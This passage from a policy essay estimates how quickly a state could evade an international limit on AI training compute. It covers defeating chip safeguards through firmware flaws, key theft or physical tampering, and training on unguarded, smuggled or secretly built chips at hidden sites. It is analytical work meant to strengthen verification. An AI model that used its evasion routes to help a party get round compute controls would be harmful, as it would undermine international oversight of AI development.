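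With a million chips and a fleet-wide defeat of the safeguard, the 10^27 run would take 29 days. If the state instead had to convert chips at 2,000 a day, the same run would take 171 days and finish with two-thirds of the chips still unconverted. Chip-by-chip conversion adds the most time when the run would otherwise be short, either because it is small or the state has many chips. Against a state with a huge stock of guarded chips, whether the safeguard can be defeated fleet-wide or only chip by chip may be its most important property.

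The example also assumes that the data centre already exists. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a cluster of 100,000 chips costs three to five billion dollars and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of power. A state that had the chips but nowhere to run them would need more time. According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. The fastest planned one-gigawatt site, which could power several such clusters, is due to take 12 months.

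A last simplification makes the times too short, because the formula covers only one successful run and developers experiment a great deal first. Epoch AI found that most of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other research, not to the final training runs. If a state had to do all that work on the same chips after breaking out, it would need more than twice as long as the formula gives. An experienced developer could do much of it beforehand in permitted runs, so the extra time would be longer for a newcomer than for the United States or China.

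### Proposed limits and current models

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), another MIRI paper, makes the most detailed proposal for a limit. It would forbid training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Further training of existing models would have a lower limit of 10^23 FLOP, because developers have already trained many of them with more than 10^24 FLOP and released the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Runs above 10^22 FLOP would need approval and monitoring.

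The largest training runs to date are hundreds of times bigger than any of these limits. Epoch AI lists Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, as the largest known run. It was already the largest known run in September 2025, when the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) asked whether anyone would reach 10^27 FLOP before June 2027.

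Developers often keep their training compute secret, but Vladimir Nesov's *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* estimates about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for the largest models of 2026, probably including Anthropic's Mythos 5. A comment under *My picture of the present in AI*, apparently also by Nesov, gets the same number from the formula used here, assuming the equivalent of 200,000 H100s running for three months at 8-bit precision and 40 per cent utilisation. The estimate is an outsider's inference from the hardware that companies had available, so it could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

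The table shows how long the 100,000 chips of the example would take over each of these runs after a fleet-wide defeat.

| Run | Size | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed threshold for monitoring | 10^22 FLOP | 4 minutes |
| Proposed limit on further training of existing models | 10^23 FLOP | 42 minutes |
| Proposed limit on new models | 10^24 FLOP | 7 hours |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 146 days |
| Largest models of 2026, Nesov's estimate | 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP | 380 days |

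The shortest times are unrealistic, because a small run cannot make full use of 100,000 chips. But even if the 10^24 FLOP run took ten times as long, it would finish in three days, too soon for any government to detect it, agree on what it had seen and respond.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the existence of AI chips may make breakout time too short. They write that breakout might take a decade or more if governments decommissioned the chips and the factories that make them. They chose to keep the chips, so that people could go on using existing models, and to rely on monitoring and enforcement.

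They did apply the arithmetic to chips that nobody monitors. Under their proposal, any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s must be in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, assuming 8-bit precision and 50 per cent utilisation. The proposal therefore secures a long breakout time for small clusters by limiting the number of chips. Declared data centres lack this protection, so any delay there has to come from a safeguard or from inspectors who can have the chips switched off.

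### What counts as success

In the example, the run takes hours to reach the proposed limit and more than a year to match the largest current models. The choice of endpoint changes the result far more than any of the uncertainties about chips or conversion.

Analysts of Iran's nuclear program could choose a threshold more easily. The IAEA's figure of 25 kilograms is partly a convention, but a bomb does need a certain amount of uranium. There is no known amount of computation at which a model becomes dangerous.

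Nuclear inspectors can estimate a country's breakout time and schedule their visits by it. For AI, there is not "anything like a mature science of predicting improvements", which Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, consider a serious obstacle to borrowing from nuclear inspection. New abilities can appear unexpectedly, and researchers poorly understand how a model's performance depends on its training compute.

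*AI breakout time*, a September 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, adds that AI progress speeds itself up. Developers use each model to help build the next, so the last fifth of the way to a dangerous model may take much less time than the fifth before it. The post contrasts this with uranium, arguing that each pound takes the same work. The contrast is only partly right, because the last stage of enrichment to weapons-grade uranium is also very short. But engineers can calculate exactly how long that stage takes, while AI researchers have no equivalent formula.

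Models of AI progress depend heavily on their assumptions. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) measures capability on a scale from a system that automates the engineering of AI models to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, crossing the scale takes 18 months, with about 15 spent on the first half and about three on the second. Gan, an economist, took the 18 months from a published scenario and assumed the rate of acceleration. The figures are not a forecast, but they illustrate how badly a simple extrapolation could mislead an inspector.

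One reply to the objection is that an agreement can avoid defining danger by forbidding training runs above a certain number of FLOP, and the time needed to complete such a run can be calculated. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it, so they settle for limiting computational resources, which they call "an available proxy". A major advantage of FLOP is that outsiders can estimate them. When a developer publishes no figure, Epoch AI estimates one from the hardware and how long it ran, or by counting the operations that the training required.

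This reply works if the question is when a state will have broken the rule. Governments that disagree completely about the dangers of AI can still agree on how long 100,000 chips take to perform 10^26 FLOP. The reply works less well if the question is how much time governments have to prevent harm, because models trained with the same number of FLOP can differ greatly in what they can do. GPT-4.5 was a very large model, but an Epoch analyst quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* believed that OpenAI considered it worse at writing software than a smaller model from Anthropic. Earlier GPT models were each roughly a hundred times larger than the last, but GPT-5 did not continue that pattern, which would have required 10^27 FLOP.

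A limit on training also doesn't cover the computation a model uses afterwards to work on a problem. *Beyond Training* (2026) treats heavy use of this computation as a separate loophole, since it can produce frontier performance without more training. And better algorithms steadily reduce the FLOP needed for a given ability, so any fixed limit becomes less strict over time.

Negotiators can allow for these errors by setting the limit well below the level that worries them. Scher and colleagues set theirs slightly below the size of good models from 2025 and below the point at which they expect danger with that year's algorithms. Such a limit is more like the 3.67 per cent cap on Iran's enrichment than the 25 kilograms. A country that enriches to 5 per cent does not yet have a bomb, but it has broken a clear rule while others still have time to act. Similarly, a state needs 7 hours to pass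 10^24 FLOP, but the time left to stop it depends on the size at which runs become dangerous. The state would still have most of 292 days to go if that size is 10^27 FLOP, but less than three days if it is 10^25.

A FLOP limit gives negotiators an endpoint that everyone can count, but they still have to predict what models can do, both when they choose the limit and whenever algorithms improve. The objection still partly holds, because nobody can be confident which size of training run to use, although anyone can calculate breakout time for a given size. An estimate that reflects this uncertainty would give breakout times for several sizes instead of a single number like Iran's one year.

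*AI breakout time* proposes handling the uncertainty differently, by measuring the time needed to get from the most capable permitted model to a dangerous one. It would aim for two to three years, in the hope that the true figure would be at least one. This would measure what people actually fear, but calculating it requires predictions that Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse think nobody can make, and the margin of a year or two is the author's guess. The author also believes that AI is only one to two years from being able to improve itself without human help. If that is right, existing models already leave too little time, so the post suggests destroying some of them, including GPT-6.

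Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse argue that if inspectors cannot know how often to visit, the hardware itself should block forbidden runs. That would make breakout time unnecessary, provided that no state could defeat the hardware. If one could, other governments would still need to know how long the rest of the breakout would take.

### A finished run and a decisive lead

How much a finished run matters depends on the danger in question. Scher and colleagues mainly fear that people will lose control of a superintelligent AI, one much better than humans at every cognitive task. They use "breakout" to mean an attempt to build such a system before anyone can stop it. If a single run could produce one, responding after the run finished might be too late.

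Governments may worry more about a rival gaining a decisive military or economic advantage. To gain one, a state that has finished its run still has to test the model, put it to work and turn its abilities into weapons, intelligence or growth. Barnett and Scher list converting better AI into a decisive advantage as a separate challenge from keeping a lead in AI. Gan assumes that a leading country's breakout would become decisive only after 12 months of progress at full speed. Even if that figure is wrong, some such delay seems likely, and it would give other governments time to respond after the run ends as well as before.

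A state might also finish a forbidden run without gaining any lead. In the worked example, 100,000 chips take most of a year to perform 10^27 FLOP. If Nesov's estimate is right, a few companies already have models trained with about that much compute, so the state's new model might only match what others had before the agreement. The lead depends on the best model that everyone else is allowed to keep, and on whether they resume their own training once they discover the breach.

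Still, the end of the training run is a practical endpoint. Until then, the project depends on a large data centre, which others can cut off from power, sabotage or bomb. Afterwards, the state has model files that it can copy and hide, so destroying the data centre no longer takes the model away.

Even that deadline is not exact, because developers save copies of a model throughout its training. If an attack stopped the 10^27 run after 200 days, the state could keep a model trained with almost 7 × 10^26 FLOP, more than Grok 4 received. It could use that model as it was or continue training it elsewhere. A response shortly before the end of a long run may therefore prevent very little.

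## How long a hardware safeguard would hold against a state

The worked example treated the state's preparation as finished and had to assume a rate of conversion. The evidence on how long preparation and conversion would take consists of designers' estimates, the history of secure hardware made for other purposes, and recent research on the security features of data-centre chips.

### Breaking one chip and breaking all of them

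A laboratory that gets past the safeguard on one chip shows that the safeguard can be broken. To train a large model, a state has to break it on tens of thousands of chips, and how much work each additional chip takes depends on the method of attack.

| Route | Preparation | Work on each further chip | Form of defeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw in the firmware | Find one exploitable mistake | Load software, which a data centre can automate | Fleet-wide |
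| Theft or extraction of a shared key | Succeed once, in a laboratory or by espionage | Almost none | Fleet-wide |
| Physical work on each enclosure | Develop a reliable procedure, train staff, buy equipment | Skilled manual work, with some chips lost | Chip-by-chip |

AI chips normally start only with firmware, the low-level software that runs a device, that the manufacturer has signed, so the state needs a mistake in a signed version or in the signature check itself. Such mistakes have happened. According to the security blog Unmitigated Risk, Google disclosed in February 2025 that a weakness in how AMD's server processors checked signatures on their microcode, a kind of firmware, let an attacker load a malicious version. A closer precedent for a limit on use is a 2021 Nvidia graphics card that slowed itself down when mining cryptocurrency. Within weeks of the card's launch, Nvidia accidentally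 released a driver that removed the limit.

Designers can keep a key that works for many chips, such as the one that signs operating licences, off the chips. But somebody has to hold the key, and spies may get it without opening any enclosures.

Giving each chip its own key helps less if the safeguard only reports on the chip's use than if it can stop the chip from running. Whoever extracts one processor's key can sign false reports that the recipient cannot tell from genuine ones, a problem that Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, describes as "break once, run everywhere". Requiring a separate report from every registered chip gives better protection, because the attacker then needs a key from each. Unique keys work better in safeguards that stop the chip from running because a licence addressed to one chip does not unlock another.

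How far physical attacks on chips can be scaled up is in dispute. Ansari accepts that a state's semiconductor laboratories could probe, alter or fully reverse-engineer a chip, but considers it economically implausible for them to do this to thousands. Ansari sees a greater danger in a backdoor that a state inserts during design, packaging or manufacture, which would spread through a whole production run. This would defeat the safeguard across the fleet before the chips were delivered, but only a state with access to the supply chain could attempt it.

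Ansari gives no cost per chip, and the judgement about physical work seems too confident. A cluster of 100,000 chips costs three to five billion dollars, so spending $10,000 to convert each chip would add at most a third to a state's bill. O'Gara and colleagues mention reports from 2023 of assembly lines that rebuilt consumer graphics cards for AI data centres. Those lines turned manual work on chips into an industrial process, although the workers did not have to get past a sealed enclosure.

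Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, are also less reassuring than Ansari. They expect that a state openly breaking an agreement might have thousands of experts disable the safeguards through a systematic process, while a covert effort might involve hundreds. The speed of either effort would depend on the share of attempts that succeed, the supply of equipment, and the time and cost of each modification.

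### What the designers claim

James Petrie wrote or co-wrote the main public proposals for licensing through firmware, off-switches built into the chip, and guarantee processors in sealed enclosures, so the estimates for these three safeguards are not independent.

Firmware licensing is the quickest safeguard to deploy. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, Petrie (2024) estimated that it could reach existing chips within a year, with a proof of concept after three months and a sturdier version after six. Nvidia's documentation indicates that the H100 already verifies its firmware and blocks rollback to older versions. Petrie suggests that physical attacks might need expensive equipment and be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips, but does not claim that the scheme would withstand them. Petrie also warns that a flawed release could remain usable indefinitely on any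 chip last updated before that release came out.

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes putting thousands of small, independent circuits in each chip to make physical attacks much more laborious. Each circuit performs some essential operation and stops when its licence runs out, so an attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the logic around them. One circuit needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, and 10,000 circuits would take up about 0.5 per cent of an H100. Petrie mainly aims to stop a secret billion-dollar project outside government, and withstanding a state that possesses the chips is a more ambitious goal.

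The paper gives one explicit estimate of how long a safeguard would take to defeat, for a variant of the circuit that uses no cryptography. Each circuit shares 10,000 secret bits with the licensor, and each licence reveals 50 of them. After five years and about 100 licences, an attacker could know up to half the bits. Forging a new licence would then require guessing about 25 of its 50 bits. That takes about 2^25 (34 million) attempts, or just over a year at one attempt per second. The calculation covers only guessing, not how long the circuit would survive in a laboratory.

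Sealed enclosures have the best commercial precedent, since banks already use sealed modules that erase their keys when someone tries to open them. In April 2025 four such devices, from IBM and Private Machines, held the highest rating under the US security standard FIPS 140, and according to Petrie and Aarne nobody had publicly broken them. They still think that states can probably compromise the best existing enclosures. They find it difficult to estimate how much it would cost an attacker to compromise each additional device, and how long conversion would take depends on that cost.

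An enclosure for AI chips is also harder to build. It has to let out up to 1,200 watts of heat per chip without leaving an opening for tools. Hardware also fails often in large clusters. Meta had 466 interruptions in 54 days while training its Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, and traced most of the unexpected ones to hardware. Designers would prefer an enclosure that nobody can reopen, so operators would need spare chips inside it or would have to replace the whole unit when parts failed.

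Ansari compares three ways of building the meter that counts a chip's operations, two of which correspond to Petrie's hardware designs. Meters spread over thousands of circuits are highly redundant, but all of them are exposed on the chip's surface, with no single barrier around them. Ansari also suspects that 40,000 transistors are too few once each circuit has its own defences against physical attack. A guarantee processor in an enclosure is easier to protect but creates a single point of failure. Adapting the performance counters that chips already contain is the cheapest option but the weakest, because the counters were made for debugging and are accessible through firmware. Ansari would use the existing counters for domestic rules, where operators cooperate, and guarantee processors for international agreements.

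An attacker could probably defeat the existing counters across an entire fleet at once. The other two architectures force an attacker to work chip by chip only if their software, cryptography and licensing keys are also secure. An error in a circuit's design would affect every chip that uses it, however many there are.

Engineers have tested parts of these proposals, such as signed firmware and sealed modules, but not the complete safeguards. O'Gara and colleagues wrote in 2025 that researchers had not yet extensively tested existing tamper protections on high-performance AI chips. Much of the research concerns smart cards and small controllers, which use far less power than AI chips.

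### The record of deployed hardware

Most of the products in the table below use confidential computing, which keeps a customer's data encrypted and isolated from whoever operates the machine. The processor also signs a statement of what software it is running, called an attestation. Safeguards that report on a chip's use would probably build on this technology. For Intel's SGX, the table gives the time from release to the first attacks that exposed signing keys, leaving out smaller leaks that researchers had found earlier.

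| Product | Released | Public defeat | Time | Did the defeat spread? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX | 2015 | 2018 | About 3 years | Yes, through software, until patched |
| AMD SEV-SNP | 2021 | 2023 | 2–3 years | Yes, through software, until patched |
| Intel TDX | 2023 | 2024 | About 1 year | Yes, through software, until patched |
| Nvidia H100 confidential computing | 2023 | 2025 | About 2 years | One physical attack can yield a key for false attestations |
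| Xbox One games console | 2013 | 2026 | Over 12 years | No, it needs work on each console |

The Xbox One is the most encouraging case. Microsoft designed the console to resist its owner, as a safeguard against a state would have to. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* credits its layered defences, hardened start-up process and strong cryptography, and notes that hackers broke into other consoles of the period earlier. Hackers eventually broke the Xbox One using fault injection, a class of physical attack that makes a chip commit errors. According to TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked*, the hack works only on the original model, not on the later One S and One X, and requires modifying each console.

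But the Xbox One was an exception even among Microsoft's own products, since the same kind of attack had broken the Xbox 360 years before, as TechSpot points out. Microsoft also let Xbox One owners run their own programs in a separate developer mode, which gave hobbyists less reason to attack the console.

The comparison with data-centre processors makes hardware safeguards look weaker than it should, because the processors' makers never promised to stop an owner with tools. In October 2025 academics used about $1,000 of equipment to extract attestation keys from Intel and AMD servers. According to Keysight, attacks of this kind once needed equipment costing a million dollars. SC Media reported that the keys could also be used to breach Nvidia's confidential computing, which relies on the host processor as well as the GPU, so the academics did not have to break the GPU itself. Neither Intel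 nor AMD plans a fix, and Intel (2025) repeated that its technology is not meant to resist such physical attacks.

Nvidia has meanwhile closed some gaps. The H100 left its main memory and the links between chips unencrypted, according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025). On the next generation, Blackwell, the protection covers systems of several GPUs and encrypts the links between them, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), though that paper measures speed, not resistance to attack. Outside researchers have only recently begun to scrutinize Nvidia's system. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) set out to explain its inner workings to give security researchers a starting point.

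### Why a state's record may differ

A state could be much faster than this record suggests. It can employ far more people than a university group, and may own the laboratories that chipmakers use to analyse faulty chips. Its companies may have helped to design or manufacture the hardware. It also has no reason to publish, so the dates in the table are the latest possible dates of the first defeat, which may have happened in secret years earlier.

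Other differences slow a state down. An academic only has to break the security of one machine on a bench and can pick the easiest target, while a state has to break the security of large numbers of the particular chips it owns and then keep them running reliably for weeks or months. Attack tools are getting cheaper, as O'Gara and colleagues note, but chips are also becoming more complicated, and their parts are now smaller than most common chip-editing tools can resolve.

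AI may shorten preparation for everyone. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic 2026). The companies did not name the algorithms, but said the newer US post-quantum standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, were unaffected.

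This matters for safeguards because licences and firmware both depend on digital signatures. Petrie's main off-switch circuit uses ECDSA, a widely used older signature method. Nobody has said publicly that ECDSA is among the weakened algorithms. But if a state learned to forge its signatures, it could license every such chip at once, and the manufacturer could not replace a method wired into the silicon. Petrie recommends mixing several kinds of circuit in each chip, some of them quantum-resistant and some without cryptography. After the December announcement, that looks like a basic requirement. Anthropic and OpenAI reported their findings to the US government, but a state planning a breakout would keep such a discovery secret.

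### What can restart or lengthen the clock

Expiring licences limit how long a state can keep using chips it has not yet converted, though they do not make a chip harder to break. Once the licensors stop issuing licences, those chips soon stop working, and the state cannot use them even for ordinary purposes until its technicians convert them.

If a licence simply permits use for a set period, a state with a three-month licence could perform about 3 × 10^26 FLOP on the 100,000 chips of the worked example without defeating the safeguard. A one-week licence cuts this to 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, still well above the limit of 10^24 that Scher and colleagues propose. Expiring licences are therefore much better at stopping long runs than short runs.

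Petrie suggests making licences valid for days, long enough to outlast a broken network connection. Owners might also save up unused licences, so Petrie proposes in the firmware paper that regulators require proof that a chip has used its old licences before they issue new ones.

Forced updates can fix firmware flaws. CNAS proposed a security module that would make users install the corrected version. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes letting the parties adjust the update interval as needed. But an update helps only if the defenders know about the flaw before the state exploits it. A state that has taken control of a chip's firmware can refuse further updates, and no update can repair a flaw in the silicon or a broken enclosure.

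Petrie recommends using a different licensing key for each batch of chips, so that one theft unlocks only one batch, and requiring several parties to sign together. Both measures are cheap, and they address key theft, which would otherwise be the route that takes the least work per chip.

O'Gara and colleagues expect each new generation of AI chips to fix the flaws of the last, so that attackers have to start again. That happens only if the designers change whatever the attack relied on, and the record is mixed. The attack on the Xbox One does not work on later models, but the academics who broke Intel's older servers soon extended their method to newer ones with a different type of memory.

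Redundant designs could make a hidden weakness less useful to an attacker. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that rival blocs each supply a security processor for the same device, which would lock if the two disagreed. Each bloc could also build its own enclosure, one inside the other. The paper suggests this might raise the cost of the security measures from about 5 per cent of the chip's price to about 10 per cent. An attacker would need to defeat both designs, but separate teams could work on them at the same time. Two safeguards that each take two years to break might therefore delay a state by little more than two years, unless the outer one keeps the state from studying the inner one.

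Random inspection of new chips makes it riskier for a state to tamper with the supply chain. If inspectors test a share p of all chips and the state has altered n of them, the chance that the sample includes at least one altered chip is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Testing one chip in 1,000 gives a 63 per cent chance of this if 1,000 chips have been altered, and near certainty if 10,000 have. The test must still detect the alteration, which is doubtful for a subtle backdoor. Inspections after delivery make it harder to convert chips secretly over several years, though they do not slow the technicians down.

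### What range of times the evidence supports

A state would probably need at most one to three years to prepare to break safeguards that rely on firmware and current confidential computing, since academics have done it in that time. Converting the chips would then take days.

The evidence on purpose-built enclosures and off-switches is much thinner. It is compatible with a safeguard holding for anywhere from a year or two, as with the processors, to more than a decade, as with the Xbox One. A state's resources make the lower half of that range more likely, especially for a first generation that designers have rushed into production. This is a judgement from a handful of products, none of which is known to have faced a state attack of the relevant kind.

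The time needed to convert each chip is still a guess. If it were two days instead of half a day, conversion in the worked example would take 200 days instead of 50. Researchers could measure this fairly cheaply. CNAS recommended a public prize for finding weaknesses in the security hardware of current AI chips. If the organisers also recorded how long the winners took to convert their second, tenth and hundredth chips, governments would have a first real estimate of the conversion rate.

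## Ways to train without breaking a safeguard

A state that has enough unguarded chips can carry out a prohibited training run without touching the safeguards on its other chips. It might also divert chips before anyone registers them, or make its own. Breakout time is therefore the shortest time over all the routes open to the state:

Breakout time = the smallest of (time by defeating the safeguard, time on existing unguarded chips, time with diverted chips, time with newly made chips)

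A stronger safeguard lengthens breakout time only while defeating it is the fastest route. Once another route is faster, improving the safeguard adds nothing.

For smaller runs, a few unguarded chips are enough to reach that point. In the worked example, a state has 100,000 guarded H100s and converts 2,000 a day. The table shows how many unguarded H100s would finish each run just as soon, both if the state still has two years of laboratory work to do on the safeguard and if it has none left.

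| Size of run | Two years of preparation left | Preparation finished |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 40 chips | 5,400 chips |
| 10^26 FLOP | 3,700 chips | 54,000 chips |
| 10^27 FLOP | 28,000 chips | 92,000 chips |

Suppose the state has 20,000 unguarded chips and wants to complete the largest run. Training on those chips alone would take four years. Defeating a two-year safeguard, converting the guarded chips and training on them would take 2.9 years, so the safeguard still determines breakout time. If the safeguard took four years to defeat, or even ten, breakout time would rise only to four years, because the state would use its unguarded chips instead.

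The state can also combine routes. If it started on the 20,000 unguarded chips and added the guarded ones as it converted them, it would finish in 2.4 years instead of 2.9. The time needed for the fastest single route is therefore an upper limit on breakout time.

Most ways around a safeguard resemble sneak-out in the nuclear case. A state that fears being stopped may prefer a slow, secret route to a fast, obvious one, as US officials expected Iran to. Other governments therefore also need to estimate visible breakout time for each route. Chips are the main scarce input for a hidden data centre, because software and data are easy to copy.

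### Unguarded chips already in use

A state that already has unguarded chips in working data centres needs only the time it takes to complete the training run. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* estimated that by the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI accelerators and China 4.6 million. Safeguards that limit training did not yet exist outside the laboratory, so practically all of these chips are unguarded.

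Many of the Chinese chips are much weaker than an H100. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) implies that China has a total of about 2 million H100-equivalents. Used together at 40 per cent utilisation, they would complete a 10^27 FLOP training run in 15 days. They are spread across many companies and sites, but a tenth of them would still need only 146 days. CSIS argues that national totals matter less than how much computing power a country can concentrate in one AI laboratory.

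The stock of chips without safeguards is still growing. The United States now lets Nvidia sell the H200, a more powerful version of the H100, to Chinese customers. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, wrote in July that Beijing had reportedly allowed Alibaba, DeepSeek and ByteDance to buy it. Any chip sold before safeguards are ready can be used for a breakout until it wears out or someone brings it under control.

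New guarded chips reduce the unguarded share of the world's stock, but breakout time depends on the number of unguarded chips. If the stock grew tenfold and every new chip had a safeguard, 90 per cent of chips would be guarded, yet the old ones could do as much training as before. To lengthen breakout time, governments have to retire the old chips, add a safeguard to them through firmware, or watch them in some other way.

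Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, favour putting every AI chip in a monitored facility. Inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power and network traffic would supplement the safeguards on the chips. They leave open whether measurements from outside can cover every chip that lacks built-in security. As a last resort, the operator would cut the power to the whole building. That would work against a company, but a state in open breakout could expel the inspectors and keep the power on. Other governments would have a warning from the monitoring, but the state could keep training on the old chips at full speed.

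### Chips diverted before registration

The best evidence on diversion comes from smuggling. Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate equals about a third of China's computing power and 3 per cent of the world's.

Epoch AI estimated the number of diverted chips in two ways. It first added up the chips that indictments and news reports described as diverted or missing, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases, guessing that outsiders had noticed about a quarter of the diversion, but possibly as little as 10 per cent or as much as 80. This gave a median of 530,000. For the second estimate, it multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by the amount each sold, and got 700,000. The two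 results agree fairly well, but both depend heavily on guesses about undetected activity.

Some suspected smuggling cases were very large. US prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips through a front company. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia counted the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, reported in September that restricted chips were still reaching China, partly through universities and shipments via Southeast Asia.

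The speed of this route depends on how fast chips arrive. If r chips arrive each day and start work at once, then after t days r × t chips are running, and on average half that number have been running throughout. They have done r × t² ÷ 2 chip-days of work. A run that needs W chip-days therefore takes:

t = √(2W ÷ r)

Epoch AI's central estimate for 2025 alone is 480,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, or about 1,300 a day. At that rate, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take 67 days from the first delivery and a run of 10^27 would take 211. Training time varies inversely with the square root of the delivery rate, so uncertainty about smuggling has a less than proportional effect on it. Across Epoch AI's whole range for 2025, the larger run would take between 129 and 336 days. A real project would take longer, since the smuggled chips went to many buyers and a single project would have had to collect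 them all.

Smugglers have also been evading export controls, which were not designed to account for every chip. An agreement could do better by tracking each new chip from the factory through testing and packaging to its installation in a monitored facility, as Koopmanschap and Barten propose. They expect this to keep working even if a violation needs fewer chips, although stealing enough chips would then be easier.

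A safeguard that keeps a chip locked until it receives its first licence also makes a stolen chip less useful, because the state still has to defeat the safeguard. Diversion only lets the state avoid registering the chip. A safeguard that only reports the chip's location doesn't have this effect, because the state can keep training on the chip after the reports stop. Diversion is therefore most valuable before production of guarded chips begins, when a state can stockpile unguarded ones for later use.

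### Secret and independent chip production

A state that made its own chips could leave the safeguard out. But making the most advanced chips depends on a few companies. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory, which only three companies make. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a secret factory for frontier AI chips is infeasible today and will probably remain so for some years. They base this judgement on the structure of the industry and do not calculate how long a state would need.

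Simpler chips would need simpler factories, and a state could use more of these chips, but doing so would require more electricity and more connections. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that secret factories may become feasible if smaller amounts of computing power become dangerous. They point out that such a factory would still be larger and easier to find than the data centre it supplied.

A country might also build an independent chip industry openly and later refuse to install safeguards. China is the obvious candidate, since its government is pressing its AI companies to become self-sufficient. FDD described the H200 as far more advanced than any competing Chinese chip, so China has not yet caught up. But this route needs no secrecy before the breakout, and an agreement lasting decades would give a country plenty of time to prepare.

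Once a factory is running, the rest could be quick. At an output equivalent to 10,000 H100s a month, the formula gives 132 days for a run of 10^26 FLOP and 419 days for 10^27. Nearly all the uncertainty is about how long the state would take to reach that output, which is one of Barnett and Scher's open questions.

### How many chips could be hidden

Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's data to estimate how many chips might be unaccounted for. Epoch AI had traced about 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China without naming an owner. The other 3.36 million belong to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. They treat that as an approximate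 upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

Most of the 4.5 million untraced chips are probably doing ordinary work for companies too small to appear in the data, and nothing suggests that anyone has secretly gathered a million of them.

The figure for traced chips is also less reassuring than it looks, because a chip's owner can be known when its location is not. Epoch AI's catalogue of data centres covers facilities with only 15 per cent of the 20.2 million, though it was meant to include only the biggest sites. A government could also order a company it controls to hand over chips that outsiders had already traced to that company. A million is therefore not a firm upper limit for a state that can draw on its own industry.

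Satellites can help find the buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. A data centre that size needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which look out of place on such a small building. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same air-cooled equipment as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container.

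The 10-megawatt figure comes from one public study, in which Joshua Clymer tested a program for recognising data centres. The program found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones, the largest of which used 3.2 megawatts. Four cases are too few to establish a threshold. Intelligence agencies may do better than a public study, but none of the test sites was deliberately hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten think that hidden facilities with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s cannot be ruled out, although the upper end would be hard to conceal.

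Recognising a data centre also doesn't show what its chips are doing. A study that Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimated that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts. Inspectors would have to distinguish any prohibited project from the legitimate ones.

Whether the smaller sites matter depends on the limit on training compute. The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would forbid training runs above 10^24, 10^25 or 10^27 FLOP. The table shows how long a single site would need to reach each limit, assuming the same chip speed and utilisation as before.

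| Chips at the site | Power | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 10 MW | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 H100s | 1 MW | 29 days | 10 months | 80 years |
| 100 H100s | 0.1 MW | 10 months | 8 years | 800 years |

A state could exceed the strictest limit in a month using one building that would probably go unnoticed in satellite images. To reach 10^27 FLOP in a reasonable time, it would need either a very large site or many small ones working together.

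### Training spread over many small sites

Dividing a training run among small sites makes a state's chips easier to hide, though it doesn't give the state any more of them. This is difficult because chips normally exchange results constantly during training, and links between distant buildings are too slow for that.

Low-communication methods reduce this traffic. With Google DeepMind's DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their updates. A later version sends the updates a piece at a time while training continues, and shrinks them by rounding each number to four bits. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 398*, reported that models with 35 million to 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) trained this way scored about as well as models trained normally.

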